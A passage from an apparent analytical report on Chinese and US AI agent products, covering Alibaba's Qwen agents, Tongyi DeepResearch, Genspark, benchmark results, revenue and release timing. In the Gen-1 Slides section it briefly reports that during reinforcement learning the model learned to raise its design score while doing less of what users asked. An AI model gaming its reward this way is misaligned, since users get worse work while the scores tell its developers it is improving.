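The second version completed 66 of 88 tasks, compared with 38 for the first. The planning agent helped most. Without it, success on the simpler tasks fell from 88.6% to 59.1%.

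Alibaba's Qwen-VL model only described icons in this system. When the researchers replaced GPT-4V with the stronger Qwen-VL-Max, it got 42.1% of individual steps right in the simpler tasks, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4V. At those rates, if errors went uncorrected, a five-step task would succeed about 1% of the time with Qwen-VL-Max and 68% with GPT-4V.

### Alibaba's own screen models

Mobile-Agent moved to an Alibaba model some time between June 2024 and the end of 2025, by which time it was running on GUI-Owl. By then Alibaba's general vision models could also operate a screen. Qwen2.5-VL, released in January 2025, could read a screenshot and give the coordinates for a tap, so it didn't need separate tools to find words and icons.

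General models have since almost caught up with specialist ones at locating buttons. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution professional software, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 68.4% and the largest GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 72.9%, according to the MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). The newer Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 68.9%, or 79.0% when it could zoom in.

### Tongyi DeepResearch

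Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba released in September 2025, answers hard research questions. It can use a search engine, Google Scholar, a web page reader, a file reader and a Python interpreter. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion at a time, about a tenth as many as Kimi K2 uses.

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained the model without human annotators. Software collected facts from the web, linked them in a network and turned small parts of the network into questions. If the network linked an architect to a museum, the museum to a port and the port to a flood, a simple question would ask who designed the museum. A harder one might ask who designed the museum that opened two years after a flood in a certain country's largest port. The agent has to identify the port and the museum before it can look up the architect, but the network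 already contains the answer. ByteDance used similar questions for UI-TARS-2.

Other open models attempted the questions, and Alibaba kept only the good attempts for Tongyi DeepResearch to imitate. Before this stage, Alibaba had trained the model on many synthetic plans, chains of reasoning and choices between possible next steps. Most developers leave such material until the end of training. Alibaba argues that this delay forces a model to learn to follow instructions and to act as an agent at the same time, which makes both harder.

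The last main stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before training on the live web, Alibaba tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which was cheap and never changed. It left out questions that the model always or never got right, and added harder ones as the model improved. Alibaba concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

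Tongyi DeepResearch can also work from a running report, which saves input space. At each step it receives only the question, the report, its last action and the result. In "Heavy Mode", several agents each research the whole question this way, and another model combines their reports. Kimi's Agent Swarm instead divides a job into parts.

These were the results in 2025, without Heavy Mode:

| Test | Tongyi DeepResearch | Kimi-Researcher | OpenAI's Deep Research |
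|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
| BrowseComp | 43.4% | not reported | 51.5% |
| BrowseComp in Chinese | 46.7% | not reported | 42.9% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0% | 69.0% | not reported |

OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the model on both versions of BrowseComp, although Alibaba wrote that the model "consistently" surpassed systems such as o3. Heavy Mode, which runs several searches for each question, raised the model's English score to 58.3%. The results were impressive for such a small model, though less than a year later Kimi K3 scored more than twice as high on BrowseComp as the model had without Heavy Mode.

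### What the Qwen app can do

Alibaba opened the Qwen app to the public on 17 November 2025. On 15 January 2026 it connected the app to five services: the shopping site Taobao, the fast-delivery service Taobao Instant Commerce, the payment app Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map app Amap. For a trip, Qwen can compare and book flights and hotels through Fliggy and plan the route with Amap, according to Alibaba (2026).

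This kind of direct connection is a form of tool call. The agent sends a request with details such as the product and the address, and the service returns prices and delivery times as data, so the agent doesn't have to read a screenshot or find a button.

More than 400 services were available at launch, including over 50 from government, according to eHangzhou's *World's first 'comprehensive AI shopper' debuts in Hangzhou* (2026). The agent could not complete all of them by itself. For passport renewals and household registration, for example, Alibaba promised only guidance and links to the official channels.

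Shopping was also limited at first. Users could order and pay for food in the chat, but Qwen recommended other goods only in certain categories, and users had to buy them on Taobao. In May 2026 Alibaba gave Qwen access to the full catalogue of Taobao and its sister site Tmall, which has more than 4 billion products. Qwen can now also handle deliveries and after-sales service, according to Global Times' *Alibaba integrates Qwen AI with Taobao*.

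The January release also included an invitation-only test of Task Assistant, which was closer to Kimi's OK Computer. It could process 100 documents at once or build a simple web app. It could also phone a restaurant, ask for a child seat and give the user a transcript of the call.

### One order, step by step

Yicai Global's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem* gives the example of a user who asks for a cup of coffee. Together with descriptions from Michigan Public (2026) and Alibaba, it suggests an order like this:

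1. The user types "Help me order a cup of coffee".
2. Qwen recommends drinks from nearby shops. If the user has Alipay, it already knows where they are.
3. The user picks a drink and says how they like it.
4. Qwen prepares the order through Taobao Instant Commerce and applies any discounts.
5. The user confirms the payment, which takes one tap. Qwen may not pay without this confirmation.
6. Alipay makes the payment, and a courier delivers the coffee.

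At the launch event, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia ordered 40 cups of bubble tea in this way. TMTPost's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Launches AI Shopping With Full Ecosystem Integration* describes the payment as automatic, but according to Alibaba's own statement, payment requires explicit confirmation. Wu probably confirmed the payment in the chat and Qwen did the rest.

A later feature lets users approve a purchase in advance. In Taobao's version of the assistant, users can set a target price for a product, and the assistant orders it automatically if the price falls that far within 30 days, according to Inside Retail's *Qwen meets Taobao*. Someone who forgets about the request could end up with a product they no longer want.

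### Ten million orders in nine hours

In February 2026 Alibaba promoted the app with a 3 billion yuan ($433 million) campaign, which included bubble tea vouchers that people could redeem by asking Qwen to order. They placed more than 10 million orders in the first nine hours, according to TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* (2026). Servers crashed, and shops and couriers were overwhelmed. Geo News' *Alibaba's Qwen not working, not issuing coupons* reported that Qwen stopped issuing coupons and told users that too many people were taking part.

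These failures came from a lack of capacity rather than from the agent misunderstanding instructions. They show that a direct connection is only as dependable as the servers and shops behind it. Alibaba also relied on a competitor, WeChat, to spread the offer. On 6 February WeChat blocked the voucher link, saying the campaign harassed its users.

The 10 million orders are weak evidence of how many people would shop through a chatbot without free tea. The app had already passed 100 million monthly users by mid-January, before the campaign, which is a better sign of interest, though many of them may only have asked it questions.

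Sales of QwenWork, an AI subscription from Alibaba, are even weaker evidence. In a promotion for Singles' Day, China's big November shopping festival, the livestreamer Li Jiaqi sold about 100,000 monthly subscriptions in 30 minutes. Radar Digital's *Lipstick King sells 100,000 AI subscriptions on Taobao* (2026) reports that the price had been cut from 28 yuan to 0.01 yuan, so these sales brought in about 1,000 yuan.

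### Direct connections or taps on a screen?

Alibaba's research on screen agents helps explain why the app uses direct connections. The MAI-UI team reviewed every run in which Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general model, had failed at a task on a real phone. These were the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | 24.7% |
| Not finding a function deep inside an app | 19.5% |
| Pop-ups, captchas and blank pages | 18.2% |
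| Repeating an action that didn't work | 14.3% |
| Overshooting on sliders and date pickers | 9.1% |
| Forgetting what it had already done | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.7% |

For example, the model mistook the grey hint in an empty search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. A direct connection avoids most problems of this kind. The agent sends a date as a value instead of scrolling through a date picker, and no advertisement can cover the form. However, it can still choose the wrong product or forget part of the request.

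However, Qwen can order only from services that have agreed to connect. Alibaba could start quickly because it owned four of the first five services and about a third of Ant Group, which runs the fifth, Alipay. It then had to recruit others, beginning with brands such as KFC, Luckin Coffee and several airlines (Li, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*, June 2026). In August it let other companies build their own agents inside the app. The courier company SF Express has one that remembers a user's address and arranges a delivery (China Economic Review, *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers*, 2026). But Alibaba's competitors have little reason to join. Meituan, for instance, runs a food delivery service that competes with Taobao's.

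A screen agent can use a competitor's app without such an agreement, but the competitor can try to block it, as WeChat did with the Doubao phone. Direct connections are therefore better for buying from a partner, and screen control is most useful for everything else.

### Qwen-UI-Agent combines both

Alibaba launched Qwen-UI-Agent on 20 August 2026. The model can tap a screen, type commands into a terminal and call outside services, all within one task. Its main version has 27 billion parameters.

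In Alibaba's example, the agent notices a message on the user's phone that their flight has been cancelled. It searches for other flights through a direct connection and asks the user to approve one. It then rebooks by tapping through an app and reschedules a meeting on the user's computer. The model also stops before making payments, deleting data or granting access to private information, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

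Qwen-UI-Agent can send several actions at once, whereas UI-TARS takes a new screenshot after every action. On OSWorld-Verified, about 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's outputs were batches, averaging three actions each. Batching saves time when the steps are predictable, such as filling in a row of a spreadsheet. But the agent can't see the screen between the actions in a batch, so an unexpected pop-up could disrupt the remaining actions.

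Alibaba trained the model on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps, as well as on up to 10,000 virtual devices at a time. One stage of training scores each action separately:

reward = F × (w₁ × C + w₂ × C × Q − λ₁ × S − λ₂ × L)

F is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the model chose the right type of action, and Q measures how good the action's details were, such as how close a tap came to its target. S penalises wrong actions in sensitive situations, and L penalises repetition. The other symbols set how much each part counts. A tap in the wrong place therefore earns some credit if a tap was the right action, but less if the model is repeating itself.

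The next stage rewards the model for completing whole tasks. Alibaba occasionally retries tasks that the model keeps failing, and returns a task to full training once the model begins to succeed at it. Zhipu's MobileRL drops such tasks permanently.

| Test | Qwen-UI-Agent | ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld-Real (real phones) | 92.2% | 88.7% | 85.4% | 84.7% |
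| MobileWorld (simulated phones) | 82.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 67.5% |

These results are strong for a model of this size. But Alibaba designed MobileWorld-Real itself and trained the model on a similar collection of real phones and Chinese apps, which probably gave it an advantage over general models.

On desktop computers, Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as H Company's Holo3 in April. It completed only 13.9% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld-v2, a newer test, though it scored 40.0% with partial credit.

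### The newest Qwen agents

Alibaba now offers its agent technology to phone makers as Qwen Intelligence. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, names the Chinese manufacturer Honor as the first partner, with its Magic9 phones due on 28 September. Honor's chief executive, Li Jian, said its assistant could carry out tasks of more than 100 steps and was 87% accurate on complex ones. IT之家's *行业首个系统级 Agent Harness 架构* (2026) also reports that the assistant has 700 built-in tools, so it doesn't have to do everything by tapping the screen.

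Alibaba has added scheduled tasks, an office assistant, a research mode and an agent marketplace to the Qwen app, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026). In October, Alibaba was testing Qwen Go, a personal assistant for jobs such as refunds and car servicing. In one demonstration, it found a delayed flight in a user's travel history and tried to phone customer support. When the call failed, it switched to text chat and negotiated 70 yuan (about $10) in compensation. The user could watch each action and stop the agent at any time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026).

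Alibaba has also designed its largest general models for agent work. Zawya's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full-Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* reports the company's claim that Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, can work alone for up to 35 hours and make more than 1,000 tool calls. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out in November as a closed model, with smaller versions to follow. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Those tests don't measure how well it can shop or operate a phone.

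## Genspark: an agent that runs on other companies' models

Unlike the five companies covered so far, which started by training models, Genspark started by building a harness and renting models to run in it, most of them American. It later began adapting open models, some of them Chinese, for its most expensive jobs.

### In what sense is it Chinese?

Eric Jing, Genspark's chief executive, was a vice president at Baidu and ran its subsidiary Xiaodu, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI agents made a splash in 2025*. Kay Zhu, the chief technology officer, worked on search at Google and Baidu. Greg Sun, who builds Genspark's phone-calling agent in Singapore, spent six years on Xiaodu's voice assistant, according to Twilio's *Greg Sun*. But Genspark's June 2026 announcement left Baidu out of its list of the founders' former employers, which named Microsoft, Google, Meta, YouTube and Pinterest.

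Genspark has a commercial reason to play down its connection to China. The Information reported in July 2025 that Chinese founders of agent start-ups were setting up in the United States or Singapore to avoid the scrutiny TikTok had faced. Genspark is based in Palo Alto and Singapore, and an employee said it had no team or business in China. It sells mainly abroad, and in January 2026 Jing called Japan one of its top three markets, according to マイナビニュース's *Gensparkが日本に上陸* (2026).

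Lanchi Ventures, a Singapore-based firm, led Genspark's $60 million seed round in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Genspark reels in $60M for its AI-powered search engine* (2024). Lanchi used to be the China arm of the Californian firm BlueRun Ventures, and Lanchi's managing partner was also an early investor in Moonshot, according to Milken Institute's *Jui Tan*. Verdict reported that investors from the United States and Singapore led the next round. The funding announcements don't give each investor's stake, so they don't show how much of Genspark is Chinese-owned. This matters because Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies.

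KrASIA counts Genspark among Chinese-built agents, but by location and market it is an American company with Chinese founders.

### From a fixed route to an open loop

Genspark began in June 2024 as a free search engine. It sent every question through a graph of steps that its developers had defined in advance. A typical AI search engine of the time expanded the user's keywords, fetched the top results, ranked them and wrote a summary.

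In Anthropic's *Genspark’s Super Agent orchestrates 150+ tools with Claude*, Zhu says this design put simple questions through too many steps, while hard ones needed steps that the graph didn't have. Time was another limit, because people expect a search engine to answer within ten seconds. Genspark first ran several searches in parallel and then let some research continue in the background for minutes, though it still followed a fixed graph. One customer had spent a week using an ordinary search engine to compare credit cards, and the background version reached the same conclusion in 15 minutes.

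The alternative was to let the model run the agent loop itself. If the tool that looks up a credit card's annual fee returns an error, the model can read the error and try the bank's website instead. A fixed graph would go on to the summary without the fee unless a developer had planned for that error.

Zhu tried this with each new leading model, about every three months for two years. The earlier models got stuck in loops, repeated the same error or kept searching when they already had enough information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the first to work. It stopped at the right point and tried another way when a tool failed.

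Genspark rewrote its product around the loop and launched Super Agent on 2 April, giving up a search engine with five million users. The launch came soon after Claude's release, which makes Zhu's account believable even though it appears in Anthropic's marketing. Still, a working agent may have been possible earlier, since Manus had launched on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though with a separate agent for planning.

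### Which model does what

Since the launch, Genspark has increased Super Agent's tools from more than 80 to over 150. Anthropic's *Genspark builds the future of AI agents with Claude* describes Claude as coordinating eight specialised models, which fits the nine models Genspark had at launch if Claude is the ninth. Together with the account from OpenAI (2025), Anthropic's customer stories suggest this division of labour:

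| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next tool and deciding when to stop | Claude |
| Combining several models' plans into one | Claude |
| Writing the code behind slides, spreadsheets and documents | Claude |
| Research in long documents, and output in a fixed format | GPT-4.1 |
| Drawing images | GPT-image-1 |
| Talking on the phone | OpenAI's Realtime API |
| Supervising the phone call | a second model, which OpenAI does not name |

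For some work, Genspark gives the same task to several models, including Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and China's DeepSeek. Another model then compares their answers, Zhu told VentureBeat. If three models each got a fact wrong 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because models that read the same web pages tend to make the same mistakes. Running three models also costs more than running one.

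### Planning a trip, model by model

Genspark's demonstration of a trip to San Diego can show how a request might move between these models. This version adds a slide deck and fills in the details from the roles that OpenAI and Anthropic describe:

1. The user asks for a five-day plan for six people, a dinner reservation that allows for a nut allergy, and slides to show the group.
2. Several models draft a plan, and Claude combines the drafts. One of them might have noticed that a museum closes on Mondays.
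3. Claude calls a search tool. GPT-4.1 reads the results and returns a list of restaurants, with the name, phone number and opening hours in separate fields. The next tool can then use the phone number directly.
4. Claude asks a map tool for walking distances. If the tool fails, Claude tries a different one.
5. Claude passes the first restaurant to the phone agent. The Realtime API holds the conversation in a synthetic voice while the second model follows it and sends guidance, such as a reminder to mention the allergy.
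6. The restaurant is full. Claude gets this result and chooses the next one on the list.
7. Once a restaurant has accepted the booking, Claude writes the code for the slides and GPT-image-1 draws a cover picture. Claude checks that nothing is missing and ends the task.

The supervising model is useful because a voice model has to reply almost immediately and has little time to check whether the call is achieving its purpose. OpenAI reports that the two models together can handle hold music and ambiguous answers. In Japan, the feature became known for calling users' employers to resign on their behalf.

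### Two suppliers, each "central"

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote an account of Genspark to sell their own models. OpenAI writes that its models are "central to this system", and Anthropic writes that Claude has "two central roles". Neither account mentions the other company, and both present the same $36 million of early Genspark revenue as a result achieved with their own products.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of the work are compatible, however. OpenAI lists jobs its models do, such as research, images and phone calls, but doesn't say which model runs the agent's loop. Anthropic says that Claude runs it, and VentureBeat, after interviewing Zhu, also described Super Agent as powered by Claude. Most likely, Claude coordinated the work and OpenAI's models did several of the specialised jobs, including one that users particularly noticed.

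This doesn't show how much Genspark pays each supplier or how well it could manage without one of them. Zhu's two years of failed tests suggest that Claude was hard to replace as coordinator in April 2025. Genspark designed the harness to accept different models, so it could in principle replace Claude with another model that ran the loop equally well. It was still using Claude as coordinator around spring 2026, when Anthropic published its later account.

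### How good is it?

At launch, Genspark claimed 87.8% on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search, read files and reason. VentureBeat compared this with a reported 86% for Manus. Both figures came from the companies. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and Manus's figure appears to be for the easiest. If so, Genspark's probably is too, and a lead of less than two points at that level is weak evidence of how the agents compare on harder tasks. GAIA also grades short factual answers, so a high score isn't evidence that the agent makes good slides or phone calls.

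Genspark later unintentionally ran a more relevant test. In summer 2025 it offered users $100 for each case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent made a better 12-page financial slide deck than Genspark did. Users found 429 cases. VentureBeat doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate how often Genspark won, but Genspark clearly wasn't always ahead on slide decks, one of its main products.

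### Revenue

Genspark's sales grew very quickly. These are its annualised figures, which multiply the current rate of subscription income up to a full year:

| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | $10 million |
| 2 May 2025 | $22 million |
| 19 May 2025 | $36 million |
| about September 2025 | over $50 million |
| January 2026 | over $100 million |
| March 2026 | over $200 million |
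| about April 2026 | $250 million |

The September figure comes from Lanchi Ventures (2025), and the January and March figures come from Silicon Valley Daily's *Genspark Crosses $100 Million in Annual Run Rate* (2026) and *Genspark Extends Series B to $385 Million* (2026). Genspark is the original source of all these figures.

Genspark's $36 million in 45 days was an annualised figure, meaning income of about $3 million a month, not $36 million already earned. A subscription cost $25 a month or $250 a year at the time, so that income would require between 120,000 and 144,000 subscribers. Annualising it also means assuming that they stay. KrASIA warned that start-ups may account for annualised income imprecisely, and reported that monthly visits to Genspark fell by 13% between April and June 2025.

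Later growth makes it unlikely that the first months were only a burst of curiosity. Investors valued the company at $530 million in February 2025 and $2.6 billion in June 2026, when its total funding passed $645 million (Axios, 2026). But in September 2026, *Genspark's Bet* (Bronsdon, 2026) still used the $250 million figure from the spring, so it is unclear how much the company has grown since.

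### The product in late 2026

Super Agent is now part of AI Workspace, a larger set of office products. In March 2026 Genspark added Genspark Claw, an agent with its own cloud computer that takes instructions through WhatsApp, Slack and other chat apps. It can do research, manage email, make calls and deploy code. Genspark said that release used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. A later version of Claw can also work on the user's own computer.

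In July, Genspark launched Workspace 6.0, which added a memory called SecondBrain that draws on email, documents and customer records. A $199 card-sized recorder feeds conversations into it. After a sales meeting, for instance, the user can text "build me slides from that conversation" without explaining who the client is.

On 3 August Jing presented GenOffice, a desktop office program with built-in AI, according to 极客公园's *实测 GenOffice Alpha 版* (2026). It began as one engineer's week-long side project, which used about $10,000 worth of tokens, and Genspark later made it open source.

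The harness now chooses among more than 70 models. Wen Sang, the chief operating officer, told Bronsdon that reasoning models plan a project, coding models build the presentation, and cheaper models do lighter work such as charts. Genspark also pays for business data from PitchBook, Crunchbase and S&P, which someone using a model on its own would have to buy separately.

### Replacing some of the rented models

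In 2025, Genspark began moving work to models it could modify. Fireworks AI's *Genspark’s Deep Research Agent Outperforms a Frontier Closed Model* describes how Fireworks and Genspark further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2 for research. Fireworks, which trains and hosts open models for other businesses, scored the result at 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the closed model and 0.65 for K2 before the extra training. It advertised a 12% improvement in quality over the closed model, but those scores give 8%. A Genspark engineer said human evaluators found the two models comparable. The more dependable advantage was cost, which Fireworks says fell by half.

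Generating slides was a bigger expense, using over a trillion tokens a month. In September 2026 Genspark introduced Gen-1 Slides, which ケータイ Watch's *Genspark「Gen-1 Slides」発表、Claude Opus 5の約1/17のコスト* (2026) calls its first in-house model. It is only partly in-house, since Genspark and Fireworks built it by further training MiniMax's M3.

The training began with examples of good decks and continued with reinforcement learning on the whole task, in which the model plans the slides, writes them as web pages, looks at the result and fixes any faults. The model is rewarded for good design and penalized for blank slides, text that runs off the page and invented content. The companies started with short tasks and lengthened them as the results improved. At one point the model learned to raise its design score while completing less of what the user had asked for, so its total reward rose but the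 decks did not improve.

Fireworks AI's *Gen-1 Slides* puts the cost of 1,000 decks at about $400, compared with $4,200 for Claude Opus 5. A $25 monthly subscription would cover about six decks at the higher cost and about 62 at the lower.

Fireworks reports that Gen-1 Slides matched Opus 5 on 200 real tasks. The test was based on Genspark's own standard of a good deck, and Genspark had trained the model towards that standard, which probably helped its score. The results with users are more convincing. Gen-1 Slides again matched Opus 5, and 3.6% of its decks received low ratings, compared with 18% for the original M3.

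Gen-1 Slides, a Chinese model adapted in the United States, is now the default in the slide tool's Standard mode and does much of the work that Claude used to do. Other parts of Super Agent may also switch to adapted models, because Genspark can apply the same training method to any open model that is good enough to start from.

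## Timing: who released what first

Which company was first depends on whether one counts a paper, an invitation-only test, a public product or a downloadable model. Zhipu released AutoGLM as a browser plugin and an invitation-only phone app in October 2024, and published a paper on it that November. It offered a cloud phone to the public in August 2025 and published the phone agent's weights on 8 December 2025. Zhipu's phone agent came more than a year before ByteDance's Doubao phone if counted from the invitation-only test, but a week after it if counted from the release of the weights.

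Reported dates for the same release can differ. Zhipu has given both 25 and 28 October for AutoGLM's first release. The AI Agent Index dates AutoGLM 2.0 to 10 September 2025, three weeks after its launch, and lists a "reflection" release on 22 March, which is probably the Rumination agent that Zhipu presented on 31 March.

### One rule for both countries

Staufer and colleagues survey only publicly accessible products, which rules out internal tools and limited pre-releases. By a similar rule, an agent counts as released on the first day that people outside the company could use it without being individually invited, even if they had to pay, live in a certain country or accept a "beta" label. Downloadable weights also count as a release, unlike papers and demonstrations.

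The last column gives the number of days from the first release of that kind by a US laboratory to the agent's release. A minus sign means the agent came earlier.

| Agent | Date | What outsiders could use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen control** | | | |
| Anthropic's computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | public beta for developers | 0 |
| Zhipu's AutoGLM | 25 or 28 Oct 2024 | browser plugin | 3 or 6 |
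| ByteDance's UI-TARS | 21 Jan 2025 | paper, with open weights | 91 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 23 Jan 2025 | preview for US Pro subscribers | 93 |
| **Research** | | | |
| Google's Deep Research | 11 Dec 2024 | feature for paying subscribers | 0 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 Feb 2025 | feature for Pro subscribers | 53 |
| Zhipu's AutoGLM Rumination | 31 Mar 2025 | free preview | 110 |
| Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher | 20 Jun 2025 | gradual rollout with a waitlist | 191 |
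| **Own virtual computer** | | | |
| Genspark Super Agent | 2 Apr 2025 | public product | −106 |
| MiniMax Agent | 19 Jun 2025 | public product | −28 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | 17 Jul 2025 | mode within ChatGPT | 0 |
| Zhipu's AutoGLM 2.0 | 20 Aug 2025 | public app and website | 34 |
| Moonshot's OK Computer | 26 Sep 2025 | test version with a free allowance | 71 |
| **Many agents in parallel** | | | |
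| Anthropic's Research | by 13 Jun 2025 | feature for paying subscribers | 0 |
| Moonshot's Agent Swarm | 27 Jan 2026 | test version | 228 |

### AutoGLM and Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic's computer use was the first of these screen agents. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes it as experimental and error-prone, with particular trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, pointed out that developers had to provide the computer, because the model only received screenshots and returned commands.

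AutoGLM followed within a week, too soon to be a copy of the release. Zhipu had been working on it since April 2023.

In a video on the project page for Zhipu's AutoGLM, the agent reserves a restaurant table for 7:30 pm on 23 October 2024. Booking sites only take reservations for future times, so Zhipu must have had a working agent no later than about a day after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's release could still have affected when Zhipu chose to launch.

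The order also depends on who is supposed to use the agent. Staufer and colleagues require that a product work with little setup and no software engineering skills. Computer use would have failed that test in October 2024, whereas anyone could install AutoGLM's browser plugin. Under this stricter rule, Zhipu was first, about three months before Operator. This ranking counts only the plugin, because the more ambitious phone app was still closed to the public.

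### UI-TARS and Operator

ByteDance's UI-TARS paper appeared about two days before OpenAI's Operator, so neither company could have copied the other's release. ByteDance published a method and a model for developers to run, while OpenAI offered a browser agent that subscribers could use immediately.

OpenAI's agent was also considerably better on the desktop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld. UI-TARS had scored 24.6% with 50 steps. The gap is about 50 of the benchmark's 369 tasks, but part of it may come from the step limit, since OpenAI notes that its model did better when allowed more steps. OpenAI gave the previous best score as Claude's 22.0%, which UI-TARS had beaten two days earlier.

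Operator was still unreliable. It created a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in only three of ten. On a venue rental site, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the prompt explained which filters to use, and in three of ten when it didn't. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) also lists slideshows and calendars as weaknesses.

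ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 passed OpenAI's reported OSWorld score on 17 April 2025, 84 days after Operator launched. This gap is a more useful measure of the lag than the two days between the companies' January releases, because it is based on the agents' performance.

### Research agents

Google released the first research agent in the table. It writes a research plan for the user to change or approve, then searches the web for several minutes, using what it finds to choose the next search (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). OpenAI's agent took 5 to 30 minutes, and was trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Moonshot later used the same general approach to training.

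Genspark's Deep Research came between them. The list of posts on Genspark's website dates it to 27 January 2025, six days before OpenAI's. Genspark is based in the United States, so this doesn't count as a Chinese lead, but it shows that later products could have followed an example other than OpenAI's.

TechNode called Zhipu's Rumination China's first open-access deep research tool, which fits the dates. According to Global Times (2025), Zhipu called it the world's first agent capable of both deep research and practical operations. That is doubtful. Manus could already research a subject and act on the results, although it was open only to invited users, and Rumination did not get its own virtual machine until weeks later.

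Zhipu released a research agent later than Google and OpenAI, but was early in offering one for free. Caixin Global's *Chinese Startup Zhipu Takes Aim at OpenAI With Free AI Agent* (2025) contrasts the free product with OpenAI's, which was limited to paying users, and says that Zhipu planned to release open models from 14 April.

Kimi-Researcher is the clearest case of a Chinese agent that followed a Western one. Even June is an early date to give for its release, because users had to join a waitlist and Moonshot AI's help page lists the launch announcement as the start of "internal testing". Its score on Humanity's Last Exam was about the same as that of OpenAI's Deep Research, released 138 days earlier. In its technical account, Moonshot AI cites Deep Research as evidence that end-to-end reinforcement learning works well for such agents. Moonshot still had to build its own training questions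 and tools, but it knew from OpenAI's example that the approach was worth the expense.

### Agents with a computer of their own

Chinese companies were ahead only in this group. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a terminal on a hosted computer, was released on 17 July 2025. MiniMax had announced its agent 28 days earlier. A reporter had found the feature open to the public on 20 May, and counting from that date, MiniMax's lead was 58 days.

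Manus also came before ChatGPT agent. It launched by invitation only on 6 March and opened registration to everyone in May, a lead of about two months under the rule used here. Although it ran partly on Claude, it counts as a Chinese product because its company was still based in China at launch. QOSHE's *Genspark Super Agent Launched* (2025) dates the launch of Genspark's Super Agent to 2 April and describes it as a direct challenge to Manus. Super Agent fits this group only loosely, because Genspark did not offer an agent with a dedicated cloud computer until March 2026.

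How impressive this lead is depends on what counts as a virtual computer. The Chinese products were early in letting one agent use a browser, files and a terminal together for a whole job, but the components were not new. Operator worked in a remote browser in January 2025, before Manus's invitation-only launch, and OpenAI's older Code Interpreter ran programs on a hosted machine before Anthropic released computer use.

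US laboratories were also building agents that worked on the user's own machine. Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, before Manus came out. It can use files and a terminal for general tasks as well as programming, so someone who judges agents by what they can do, rather than where they run, could reasonably put it first.

### Many agents at once

Anthropic described the design of its Research feature on 13 June 2025, when subscribers were already using it. A lead agent plans a search and starts several sub-agents that work in parallel, much like the orchestrator in Moonshot's Agent Swarm. Moonshot was therefore at least 228 days behind Anthropic with this basic design.

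Moonshot's contribution was the size of the swarm and the training of its orchestrator, whereas Anthropic had relied heavily on prompts. Anthropic added "agent teams" to Claude Code on 5 February 2026, nine days after Agent Swarm. These let several instances work on parts of a programming job and message one another. The gap is again too short for copying, so the two companies were probably developing larger groups of agents at the same time.

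### OpenClaw

The agent that attracted the most attention in early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source harness started by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger rather than by a Chinese company or US laboratory. It runs continuously, works with whichever model the user connects and takes instructions through chat apps. For example, a user might message it from a phone to ask it to watch for a refund email and reply if the amount is wrong.

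OpenClaw spread rapidly from late January 2026. Staufer and colleagues write that it and Moltbook, a social network for agents, arguably raised attention to AI agents, and concern about them, to new levels. But installing OpenClaw required some technical skill, and running it on a computer full of private files was risky.

Chinese companies quickly sold a way around this. In February, Moonshot introduced Kimi Claw and MiniMax introduced MaxClaw. Each runs OpenClaw on its maker's servers, with the maker's own model already connected. ByteDance's ArkClaw and Zhipu's AutoClaw followed in March. These products suit companies with cheap models, because an agent that runs continuously uses a lot of tokens.

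OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and said it would support OpenClaw as an independent open-source project. Anthropic had objected to the program's original name, Clawdbot, because it sounded like Claude. The company developed its own alternative, and in March it began letting users send instructions to a running Claude Code session through Telegram and Discord.

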